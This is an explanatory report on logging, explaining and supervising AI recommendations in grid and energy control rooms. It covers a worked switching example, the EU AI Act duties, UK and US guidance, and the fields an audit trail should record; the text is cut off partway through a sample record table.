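# Making AI recommendations auditable and explainable in critical energy operations

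## What AI recommends in energy operations and who must be able to check it

Operators of power grids, power stations, pipelines and gas plants use artificial intelligence (AI) largely for advice. Software forecasts tomorrow's solar output, flags a pump that will probably fail, or suggests which switch to open when a line carries too much power. In a call for evidence on AI in the energy system, the UK government defines an AI system broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A recommendation is an output that proposes an action or a judgement to a person, who decides whether to act on it.

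A recommendation is auditable if someone who was not present can later reconstruct both the recommendation and what people did about it. It is explainable if a person can find out why the system gave that particular output. Both properties matter more in energy operations than in most office software because an error can escalate from a wrong output to an operating action and then to physical consequences such as a blackout. Operators and engineers are the staff who deal with recommendations day to day. Operators are on shift in the control room and decide within seconds to hours. Engineers plan, maintain and investigate, and have hours to weeks to examine the same recommendation.

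### How a control room works

A control room depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment. On a power grid, most of the measuring happens at substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Instruments there measure voltage, current and power flow, and each circuit breaker (a heavy-duty switch) signals whether it is open or closed. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects these readings every few seconds, displays them on the operator's screens and carries commands back to the equipment. A historian, a database for time-stamped measurements, stores the readings for years.

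Raw readings have gaps, and they contradict each other. Grid companies therefore run a state estimator, a program that holds a model of the network and looks for the set of voltages $x$ that best fits all the readings at once, typically by minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is what that instrument should show if the true state were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the instrument's usual error. A reading far from its fitted value is suspect, and the estimator can discard it. Anyone auditing a grid recommendation should know about this step, because an AI tool in a control room may well start from the estimate and never use the raw meter readings. If an open breaker is marked closed in the network model, the AI can give bad advice even when it makes no mistakes of its own.

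The next job is to compare the estimated state with the limits of the equipment. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a perspective article whose authors include staff of the French and Dutch grid companies, list thermal, voltage and stability limits. The thermal limit is the easiest to picture: current heats a line, the metal expands, and past a certain point automatic equipment disconnects it. Operators watch for violations in the grid as it stands and also in the grid as it would be after a failure. N-1 security is the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. For line loadings it reads

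$$\rho_l^{(c)} \le 1 \quad \text{for every line } l \text{ and every single outage } c,$$

where $\rho_l^{(c)}$ is the loading of line $l$, as a fraction of its limit, once element $c$ has gone. Control-room software simulates these outages one after another and raises an alarm when one of them would cause an overload.

After an alarm, operators can reconnect parts of the grid differently, tell power stations to change their output, use batteries or limit consumption. According to Mussi and colleagues, operators find the right measure by experience, try it in a simulator and have few automated aids. Each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy takes five, the operator has 15 minutes to decide, including any time spent reading an explanation.

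The workload is growing too. The number of balancing instructions at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's grid, rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

### The kinds of AI, and how close they sit to the equipment

Industrial engineers use the Purdue model to sort computers by their distance from the machinery. Level 0 is the equipment and its sensors, and level 1 is the controllers and protection devices that act on the equipment directly. Level 2 is the supervisory screens and SCADA, level 3 is site-wide operations, including the historian, and level 4 and above are the business systems. The scheme comes from factories and fits a grid loosely (a grid control centre straddles levels 2 and 3), but it is good enough to place the four kinds of AI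 commonly discussed.

| Kind of AI | What a person receives | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Expected demand, wind or solar output | Level 3 or 4 |
| Anomaly detection and predictive maintenance | A warning that a reading is unusual or that a part will probably fail | Level 3, beside the historian |
| Optimiser | A switching action, or a set-point (a target value for a machine) | Level 3 as advice; level 2 or 1 if the output goes straight to equipment |
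| Language-model assistant | An answer in ordinary language, sometimes after a call to engineering software | Level 3 or 4 |

Forecasting is the most settled of these. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) cites an independent British review, which found that the startup Open Climate Fix halved NESO's solar forecasting errors and saved £30 million a year in reserve by combining weather forecasts, satellite images and live solar readings. Reserve is the generation that a grid operator pays to stand by in case the forecast is wrong. The operator uses the forecast to decide how much reserve to hold, so an error can still escalate even though the forecast itself recommends no action.

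Anomaly detectors learn the normal pattern in a set of readings so that readings that depart from it stand out. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one common design, the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress readings and rebuild them. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists an anomaly detector for market price spikes among its current uses of machine learning, along with a tool that forecasts state of charge and large flexible loads.

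Optimisers search among possible actions for a good one. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) point out in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* that programs trained this way for grid switching often fail by learning to do nothing, since the default arrangement of the grid is mostly fine and improvements on it are rare. Language-model assistants are the newest kind, and ERCOT regards them as supportive tools that need expert oversight.

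These outputs count as advice only if they cannot reach level 1 without a person in between. An optimiser that writes to a screen is an adviser, but it becomes a controller once someone lets it write to a set-point. Some AI already works as a controller or close to it. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, in a grid that runs faster than people can respond. Nobody can review an action like that before it happens, so the checking has to be done either when engineers set the limits within which the system may act or afterwards, from the record.

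### GridOptions and two plainer deployments

The best-documented AI recommendation tool for grid operations is GridOptions, used by the Dutch transmission grid operator TenneT. It addresses congestion, which occurs when power lines approach or exceed their limits. Operators usually relieve congestion by paying some power stations to produce less and others more, which is expensive. GridOptions instead recommends changes to the grid's topology, meaning how its parts are connected. A substation typically has two busbars (metal bars to which lines, generators and loads attach), and moving a line from one to the other reroutes power at almost no cost.

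The number of choices makes this difficult. A substation with six connections and two busbars allows $2^6 = 64$ assignments, but half are mirror images of the other half, so only 32 are distinct. Eight such substations allow $32^8$ combinations, about a trillion. Many are unusable, and a program has to compute the power flows for each combination to determine which ones.

De Jong and colleagues report that the GridOptions tool has shown that even simple topological strategies "could reduce line congestion by 10 - 20%". This is a claim about what the strategies are capable of, which is weaker than a measured drop in live operation. It is also the company's own account, since De Jong and Viebahn work for TenneT. GridOptions covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything but day-ahead planning, so the people who receive its output have hours to examine it.

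Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. That label is a bit generous unless AI is defined broadly. De Jong and colleagues describe a tool that screens topologies with fast load-flow calculations, which are ordinary physics, and its developers propose adding machine learning later to speed it up. This helps auditors because an engineer can repeat a load-flow calculation by hand or with other software.

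GridOptions searches for several good options that differ from each other and shows the user the evidence for and against each, rather than presenting one answer to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this draws on the user's expertise and reduces both blind acceptance and blind refusal. The log must also include the options the user rejected, because an auditor cannot judge whether a choice was reasonable from the chosen option alone.

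Outside the grid, the documented cases mostly concern maintenance. National Grid, which runs electricity networks in Britain and gas networks in the United States, describes a model for inspecting its underground US gas pipes. Buried steel corrodes, and pipeline companies slow the corrosion by passing a small current through the pipe, a technique called cathodic protection. Inspectors check this protection at test points along the route, and the model estimates the probability that each point would fail. This is among the lowest-risk kinds of recommendation, because an inspector finds the true answer at each point visited, and every visit adds evidence on whether the model works. But if inspectors visit only the points with high scores, nobody learns about failures at the others.

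ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs* reports that pattern recognition on power station data at the Indian utility Tata Power alerts engineers weeks or months before a failure. The article relies on a conference held by AVEVA, which sells industrial software, so a buyer should treat the claim as a vendor's until the plant's maintenance records support it. An early warning is also harder to verify than a pipe inspection because, once engineers replace the part, nobody can be certain it would have failed.

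### How far adoption had got by autumn 2026

Britain has published the most systematic review of AI use in energy. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), by Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, draws on four roundtables, more than 40 expert interviews and about 80 survey submissions from technology suppliers, researchers and network companies. Yu found AI in use for grid control, maintenance, planning and markets, but called its use "partial rather than systemic". Promising tools often stay in trial. She attributes this partly to incentives, because the benefits spread across the whole system while one company bears the cost and risk, and partly to uncertainty about how to test, validate and monitor the tools.

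*How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026), published two months earlier by the industry body techUK, is more optimistic and describes publicly funded network projects as "moving from pilots to wide-scale deployment". Both accounts may be true of different projects. But Yu's reading looks safer, because techUK speaks for companies that sell the technology, and in September the UK government again described a persistent gap between pilots and everyday use. A typical project of the period is a shared AI model for analysing images of grid equipment, which National Grid leads with four other network companies. It had passed its discovery phase and won £355,985 for the alpha phase that follows. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes a US Department of Energy programme, the Genesis Mission, that funds tools to manage grid operations and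 support operators in real time.

*AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), the full review that the government commissioned in December 2025 and published on 8 September 2026, makes recommendations in four areas: a move to risk-based operation and planning, consumer benefits from flexible demand, governance for growing autonomy, and faster deployment of proven tools. Xinhua reports target dates of 2035 for risk-based operation and 2036 for planning, and a proposed national centre to test AI tools. The government's own strategy has been delayed. In June Yu expected it before the end of the year, but in September the energy minister, McCluskey, promised it for the following year in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*.

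Risk-based operation would make recommendations harder to check. N-1 is a fixed rule, so an engineer can take yesterday's grid, remove each element in turn and see whether the rule held. Under a risk-based regime, the operator may accept the risk of a dangerous outage because a model rates it as very unlikely. A later reviewer then has to judge that probability as well as the outage's effect on the grid.

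### One recommendation and three people

In a hypothetical case, a power station sends 500 megawatts (MW) to a city by two routes. The northern route starts as two parallel lines, A and B, which join into a single line, C. The southern route is one long line, D. Power divides between the routes in inverse proportion to their reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. A and B each have a reactance of 2, C has 1 and D has 3. A and B have a combined reactance of 1, so the northern route totals 2 and carries 300 MW. This exceeds line C's limit of 270 MW, and an alarm sounds.

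An optimiser recommends opening line A. This brings the northern route's total to 3, so the power splits evenly and C drops to 250 MW. Without that explanation, the recommendation looks wrong because it takes away a healthy line.

| Situation | Line B (limit 300 MW) | Line C (limit 270 MW) | Line D (limit 400 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 MW | 300 MW (111%) | 200 MW |
| After opening A | 250 MW | 250 MW (93%) | 250 MW |
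| After opening A, then losing B | 0 MW | 0 MW | 500 MW (125%) |

The operator asks whether the grid is safe with A open. Every line is within its limit, but if B then fails, all 500 MW flows through D and overloads it. With A in service, the grid would have survived the loss of B. This toy grid is too small to be N-1 secure in any arrangement, because losing C or D overloads the other, but opening A adds one more outage that it cannot survive. So the operator needs the loadings before and after, the worst single outage afterwards, the minutes left to decide, and some idea of what neighbouring operators are doing. The neighbours matter because their actions can be hard to interpret. RAND describes thousands of simulations of a power grid in which overall performance began to slip as more grid operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

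An explanation is information on why the system gave a particular output. A useful explanation for the operator is short, such as "C is at 111%; opening A brings it to 93% but leaves the system exposed to the loss of B". The operator still needs a simulation of the switching to establish that the step is safe.

The engineer asks whether the model is right across many recommendations, and one thing to check is its objective. De Jong and colleagues used two expert programs to produce training examples for their neural networks. One minimised the highest line loading in the grid as it stood, and the other minimised the highest loading after the loss of any one line. The second operated the simulated grid better, with and without outages. A network trained only on the first program's examples might well recommend opening A without considering the loss of B. An explanation based on current line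 loadings would be accurate but would miss this flaw. ERCOT presents explanation methods as a way to make experts less hesitant to trust machine learning. That is the wrong goal for the engineer, because an accurate explanation may be a good reason to trust the model less.

The answer to the engineer's question can also change, because the grid keeps changing as lines go out for maintenance and new solar farms connect. Monitoring means continually comparing a model's inputs and outputs with what happened afterwards. It is meant to catch drift, a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that makes a model less accurate.

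After something goes wrong, an investigator asks what people knew at the time and who decided. An inquiry at NESO shows what this involves, although it had nothing to do with AI. Whistleblowers alleged that control-room staff had been encouraged to conceal or alter records of efforts to stabilise the grid during the heat of late June 2026. LBC's *Staff at Britain's grid operator did not cover up blackout risks* reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses, looked for written evidence of inappropriate version changes, and found nothing to substantiate the claims. Much of that finding rests on people's testimony about their own decisions, and nobody could give such testimony about what a model computed at 14:32 on a version that the supplier has since replaced.

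The audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which an investigator can reconstruct a recommendation and what people did with it. The investigator's questions determine most of its contents, though the law adds requirements in some places. For the opening of line A, the trail would include the estimated state of the grid, the model version, the options on the screen with their predicted loadings, the time left to decide, and the name of whoever accepted, changed or refused the advice. What was on the screen matters as much as who made the decision. The UK government warns of a future operator who is formally responsible for security but unable to scrutinise a system that processes thousands of variables per second. A log of only that operator's click would show who decided, but not that the loss of B never appeared on the screen.

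## Deciding what must be recorded, explained and supervised

Suppose a grid company wants to install the switching adviser that recommended opening line A. Before installing it, the company has to decide what the software will log, what it will show the operator and who may overrule it. Logging has to start with installation, because nobody can recover an input that the software has discarded. The company can most practically settle these questions by writing a list of requirements and noting whether each one comes from binding law, guidance or its own engineering judgement. It may depart from guidance with good reason, but a regulator can fine it for breaking the law.

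As of October 2026, little of that list is binding, and most of the specific instructions are guidance. The European Union has adopted detailed duties on AI logging and oversight, but they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. British and American energy rules hold companies responsible for the grid whatever software they use, and largely leave the logging of AI advice to them.

### What the cyber security agencies recommend

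In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published voluntary guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. It is the closest thing to a ready-made list of what to record, explain and supervise.

The agencies ask companies to inventory their AI components and log the inputs and outputs of each. They also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This matters because software may run under the account of whoever is logged in. If the switching adviser requests a simulation under the operator's name, an investigator will later conclude that the operator asked for it.

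Companies should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods, such as a minimum level of performance for the AI's outputs. Someone then has to measure that performance, and the fallback has to work when operators need it. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so a company can't rely on the fallback if its operators never practise the manual method.

People remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as one that shuts down a boiler when its pressure gets too high. The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For AI that only advises, they suggest putting its recommendations through the company's existing change-management process. That suits a maintenance alert, which leaves weeks for approval, but an operator with 15 minutes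 to relieve an overloaded line needs a faster process.

Another recommendation is to know what share of a tool's alerts are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pumps will fail this month. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps produces about 59 alerts, of which only nine (15%) are real. This detector would meet a requirement to "detect 90% of failures" but leave the maintenance team with about 50 wasted inspections, so the list of requirements also needs a limit on false alarms.

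CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage companies to look for interpretable models and explanation tools, but they note that the tools are designed to help AI developers, and they call it "an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for OT environments". A requirement that "the system shall be explainable" therefore relies on techniques that the agencies cannot confirm are adequate. It is safer to specify what the operator must see, such as the predicted loading of each line, and to require a check that works even if the explanation is wrong.

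Some requirements belong in the supplier's contract because the company cannot meet them alone. The agencies recommend that suppliers disclose the AI features in their products, let the customer disable them, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Putting this guidance in a contract makes it binding between the two parties.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. One entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and others fall on the deployer, which uses it at work. A grid company that builds an AI system to advise its own operators on switching is both provider and deployer.

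The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and track how it operates. The Act lists what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, and that list includes the people who verified each result. The provider of a switching adviser must therefore decide which events matter.

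Engineers have begun to fill that gap. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates the clauses into familiar engineering records: a log of each time the model ran, unique identifiers for datasets, and a run number from which an engineer can reconstruct how a model was made. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such records are insufficient for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. No court has settled whether this reading of the law is correct, but the argument fits the control room, where a perfect log of the adviser's output would not show whether the operator had time to read it.

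Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. The article does not require an explanation of every output. The instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only where applicable.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the switching adviser, compliance therefore depends partly on who is on shift. An operator who must phone a manager before refusing the advice has too little authority when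 the deadline is 15 minutes away.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for energy equipment. If a maintenance tool rates a transformer as healthy in January and the transformer fails in September, the company could lawfully have deleted the record in July. In its own list, the company should base the retention period on how long an error can go unnoticed.

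None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reasons include delays to the technical standards and national authorities meant to support and enforce the Act.

A system already on the market before its duties begin is exempt from them, and suppliers can sell more units of the same model, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Omnibus's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether retraining a system on new data counts as a significant design change. A cautious company might therefore avoid retraining to keep its exemption, even as the grid changes and the system becomes less accurate.

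### When advice counts as a safety component

A switching adviser is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and it is unclear whether it meets that definition. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if the provider means it to prevent or reduce danger to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance and performance optimisation, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

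With line A open, losing line B could cut power to people in the city, including some who depend on medical equipment at home. The amended text leaves open whether the software's failure or the operator's decision would have endangered them. A supplier could also fairly describe the switching adviser as a cheaper way to relieve congestion, which sounds like performance optimisation.

One argument for leaving advisory tools out of the high-risk category is that a person and a simulation stand between the output and the equipment. The original Act also describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, which fits an automatic shutdown system better than a suggestion on a screen. However, Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the presence of a person cannot be enough to make a system low-risk. This second argument seems stronger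 for a tool used when operators have only minutes to act and little chance to catch an error.

The official texts also differ on how likely the harm has to be. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation refers to systems that "could" have an adverse impact, while the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the adopted text, refers to those "likely" to have one. A switching adviser easily meets the first description but probably not the second. The binding wording, "endangers" and "would endanger", falls somewhere in between.

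Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the new exclusion in Article 6(1a). If that is right, the duties for energy supply begin eight months before companies can rely on the exclusion.

A provider can also avoid the high-risk requirements by concluding that its system falls under Annex III but poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document this conclusion before selling the system or putting it into service, and authorities can ask to see it. A grid company would be wise to write down its reasoning whichever way it decides, and to design a real-time switching adviser as if it were high-risk, because adding logs and an off switch during development costs far less than adding them to a tool that operators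 already depend on. A day-ahead load forecast or an alert about an ordinary pump is less likely to count as high-risk.

### Britain, North America and the nuclear regulators

Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published the second edition of its AI guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, in May 2026. Ofgem asks companies to keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions "in a proportionate manner", with enough detail, where necessary, for others to review the input and assure the processing. Staff should also be able to challenge outputs that look wrong or opaque. Ofgem introduces these records mainly as a way to be open with people affected by AI, and it strengthened the passages on explanation partly because of AI in customer service and pricing. Engineers can apply the same principle to control-room logs, but the guidance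 sets no minimum contents or retention period for them.

The guidance adds no legal duties, but the companies' licences are binding. Using AI does not excuse a licence breach, for which Ofgem can impose penalties of up to 10% of turnover, and a company cannot pass responsibility to its supplier. A grid company therefore has a strong reason to keep good records, even though nobody has specified exactly which ones it needs.

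In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for cyber security. According to HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a company blog, the CIP standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. The blog advises utilities to ask who approves a model, how they validate it against the physics of the grid and how they track updates. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a government request for information under an executive order of October 2023, focused on AI's possible benefits for reliability.

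The poor fit is clearest for software changes. The CIP standards require companies to keep a baseline of the software on important systems and document departures from it. That works for a program that changes twice a year, but it is less clear what counts as a departure when a model retrains every night and only its numerical weights change. A company can avoid the question by giving every retrained model a version number and treating it as a change, which an investigator will want anyway. The standards still bind the company when the advice comes from AI, and they require certified operators in real-time control positions.

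In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications*, which Ofgem lists among the frameworks it keeps under review. The paper sets out principles but does not change any country's binding requirements. Its most useful idea for other energy companies is to judge an AI system by what happens if it fails and by how much autonomy it has. By that standard, a system that summarises maintenance reports at a nuclear plant needs far less scrutiny than one that adjusts a pump, even if both use the same model.

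### Technical standards

Standards could specify what operators must log to meet a general duty, but the ones that control rooms need most are missing or unfinished. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that current international AI standards broadly suit office IT. They recommend three standards from the European standards body ETSI, which cover cyber security, including the security of training data. ISO/IEC 42001, which Ofgem is also reviewing, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification under it is evidence of orderly management but does not establish that anyone can reconstruct a particular recommendation.

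ISO and IEC have been preparing a dedicated logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the central functional safety standard, advises against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, describes ways to use AI in safety-related functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. A specification that would set them, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still being developed in 2025. A buyer should check the status of these documents before citing them in a contract.

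The EU will presume that a provider complies with a duty if it follows a standard listed for that duty in the EU's Official Journal. Ofgem's position is looser, as it may consider adherence to standards when it assesses compliance.

### Ranking three tools by consequence and time

Because so few requirements are fixed, the company has to derive most of them from the tool. Recommendations with more serious consequences deserve more checking, and the time available to act determines when that checking can happen. If the operator has 15 minutes, they can run a two-minute simulation before every action, but an engineer can't complete an hour-long review. The engineer has to do that work before the company installs the tool, or review the record after the action.

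The ranking below assumes that someone accepts a wrong output. It would be circular to assume that the operator catches the error, because the ranking is for deciding how much help the operator needs.

| | Load forecast | Maintenance alert | Switching proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of accepting a wrong output | Too little or too much reserve | A needless repair, or the unexpected failure of one machine | Overloaded lines, possibly a blackout |
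| Time to act | Hours to a day | Days to weeks | Minutes |
| Rank by consequence | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Record | Inputs, model version and forecast | Inputs, model version, alert and what inspectors found | Inputs, model version, options shown and the operator's decision |
| Explanation | Main influences, available to engineers | The unusual readings, with every alert | Loadings before and after, and the worst single outage, on the screen |
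| Supervision | Operators can adjust the forecast; engineers review its errors | An engineer approves the work | Simulation and the operator's approval before every action |
| Fallback | The previous forecasting method | Scheduled inspections | The operators' own network studies |

The load forecast ranks in the middle because its effects spread across the whole grid, but reserve absorbs most of them. If demand reaches 40,000 MW and the forecast was 3% too low, the grid is 1,200 MW short, and 1,500 MW of reserve covers the gap. If a 1,000 MW power station also fails, the shortfall grows to 2,200 MW, which exceeds the reserve. Ofgem suggests using AI forecasts together with traditional models, and a large disagreement between the two is a simple warning that operators should hold more reserve.

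The maintenance alert ranks last only while the company keeps its scheduled inspections, because a missed warning then leaves the plant no worse off than it was without the AI. If the company cancels inspections because the model predicts that equipment is healthy, a missed warning can lead to a failure that nobody was looking for. The ranking also depends on the machine, since a failed cooling fan and a failed gas compressor have very different effects on people nearby.

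Switching proposals need the most checking before the adviser is installed because operators will have little time to check them once it is in use. Engineers should test the adviser, including its objective, on past grid conditions. If the company later lets the adviser operate switches itself, the whole column will be out of date. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them.

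### Proportionate outcomes or fixed rules

Ofgem defends its reliance on outcomes by pointing out that fixed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so quickly. The same difficulty arises with the three tools, since requiring a written explanation for every output would produce forecast explanations that nobody reads and slow down an operator who needs to relieve an overloaded line. The American cyber security rules have a similar problem, because their requirements for software changes are poorly suited to a model that is retrained every night.

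Under a "proportionate" standard, the company that pays for the records also makes the first judgement about what is proportionate. Two grid companies could reasonably justify keeping quite different logs of the same product, and an investigator could not then compare them to find out whether the product had a common fault. The EU's experience also counts against relying on general duties alone. Its duty to log relevant events is close to an outcome-based rule, and lawmakers postponed it largely because providers lacked standards for how to comply.

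Recording seems best suited to a fixed rule. Logs cost little compared with the equipment they cover, every tool needs much the same core records, and a company that recorded too little cannot recover the missing information after an accident. Explanation and supervision depend much more on who is reading and how much time they have, so proportionate requirements make more sense for them. The EU already combines the two approaches in Article 12, which sets a fixed list for biometric systems and a general duty for the other systems it covers. Adding a short fixed list for control-room tools would be a modest extension.

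Until a regulator writes one, the company can write its own. For the switching adviser it might look like this:

| Requirement | Origin | Force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The grid stays within its limits whatever the AI advises | Grid rules and licences | Binding |
| The software logs every run automatically | EU AI Act; CISA and ASD's ACSC | Guidance; EU law from December 2027 if high-risk |
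| Log entries distinguish the adviser from the operator | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Guidance |
| The company keeps logs for five years | EU minimum of six months, extended by the company | Company's choice |
| An engineer can review the basis of each recommendation | Ofgem | Guidance |
| The screen shows the worst single outage after the proposed action | Engineering judgement | Company's choice |
| The operator can refuse the advice or turn the adviser off | EU AI Act, Article 14; CISA and ASD's ACSC | Guidance; EU law from December 2027 if high-risk |
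| Operators return to their own studies if simulated loadings differ from the adviser's by more than 5% | CISA and ASD's ACSC for the principle; the company for the number | Guidance |
| The supplier reports any sign of improper advice | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Binding on the supplier once in the contract |

Each requirement needs a test that the adviser could fail. To test whether it shows the worst outage, engineers can replay the case of lines A to D and check whether the loss of B appears on the screen before the operator has to decide. To test the log entries, they can have the adviser request a simulation while an operator is logged in, then ask a colleague who was not in the room to work out from the log whether the adviser or the operator made the request.

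## Building an audit trail that can reconstruct a recommendation

Like the colleague in that last test, anyone who investigates an accident months later will have only the log to work from. Where the log has a gap, they have to guess or rely on people's memories.

European investigators recently ran into such gaps. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found several interacting causes, mostly related to voltage. AI was not among them. But the panel could not establish why some power stations had disconnected before the collapse. The owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, according to passages of the final report in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid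 Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). An AI adviser's recommendations would also need to be recorded, since they may leave no physical trace, unlike the operation of a power station.

### What goes into each record

The record starts with the time, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), because local time repeats an hour every autumn when the clocks go back. How accurate the clock must be depends on what investigators will compare with the log. They can be sure which of two events came first only if the timestamps differ by more than the two clock errors added together:

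$$|t_1 - t_2| > e_1 + e_2$$

In the Spanish blackout, 727 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and another 928 MW across five provinces at 12:33:17, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing. If two recorders were each off by a second, investigators couldn't tell from them which happened first. The panel had this problem because many events fell close together and "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy". A North American standard for disturbance recorders allows an error of 2 milliseconds, according to the clock maker Arbiter Systems' *NERC PRC-002 Compliance Statement*, so investigators there can order events more than 4 milliseconds apart. An adviser that runs every five minutes doesn't itself need that precision, but investigators will have to match its log to circuit-breaker operations, and the simplest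 way to allow this is to give it the same clock as the recorders.

The audit trail needs separate timestamps for the readings, the end of the calculation, the appearance of the advice and the operator's response. On the morning of the blackout, operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. EPRI points out that rapid switching can outpace control-room tools, which typically run every five or ten minutes. Advice that appears at 14:32 may therefore be based on the state of the grid before the operator's last two actions, and a single timestamp would not show this.

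The audit trail also needs a complete copy of the readings that went into the model. Each reading needs a data-quality flag that marks it as, for example, good, out of date, typed in by hand or filled in by the state estimator. Without flags, an investigator can't tell a line that carried no power from a failed meter that sent zeros. Another flag should mark readings at the top of an instrument's range. A meter that stops at 300 MW shows 300 whether the line carries 300 or 340, and EPRI lists this clipping among the problems that recording rules should prevent.

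The record must also identify everything used to turn the readings into advice: the model's weights, the code that prepares the data, the network model and the settings. Settings are easy to overlook. If someone raises line C's limit from 270 to 310 MW for cold weather, a flow of 300 MW no longer counts as an overload, so the adviser produces no recommendation even though the model hasn't changed.

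The output field holds every option with its rank, predicted loadings and uncertainty. The uncertainty matters because a prediction of 250 MW on line C is reassuring if the error is usually 5 MW, but if it is usually 30 MW, C could still be above its limit. The explanation goes in exactly as it appeared, along with the results of any checks, including those that failed or timed out.

A software supplier is least likely to think of the fields about the operator. EPRI observes that the reports it reviewed did not document which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's work and have an interest in drawing attention to the control room, but anyone can check the observation against the published reports. For an AI adviser, the record should include an image of the screen, because the operator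 may never have seen an option that was in the output but below the edge of the display. It should also name the person who decided. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart is no evidence of human oversight under the AI Act, and that companies need to document a named reviewer, that person's authority and what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

Here is a complete record for the case of lines A to D. The adviser now offers a second option: lower the power station's output by 80 MW and make up the difference from a battery in the city. The lines then carry 420 MW, and the northern route takes 60% of that, or 252 MW.

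| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | 6 October 2026, run 163 of 288 |
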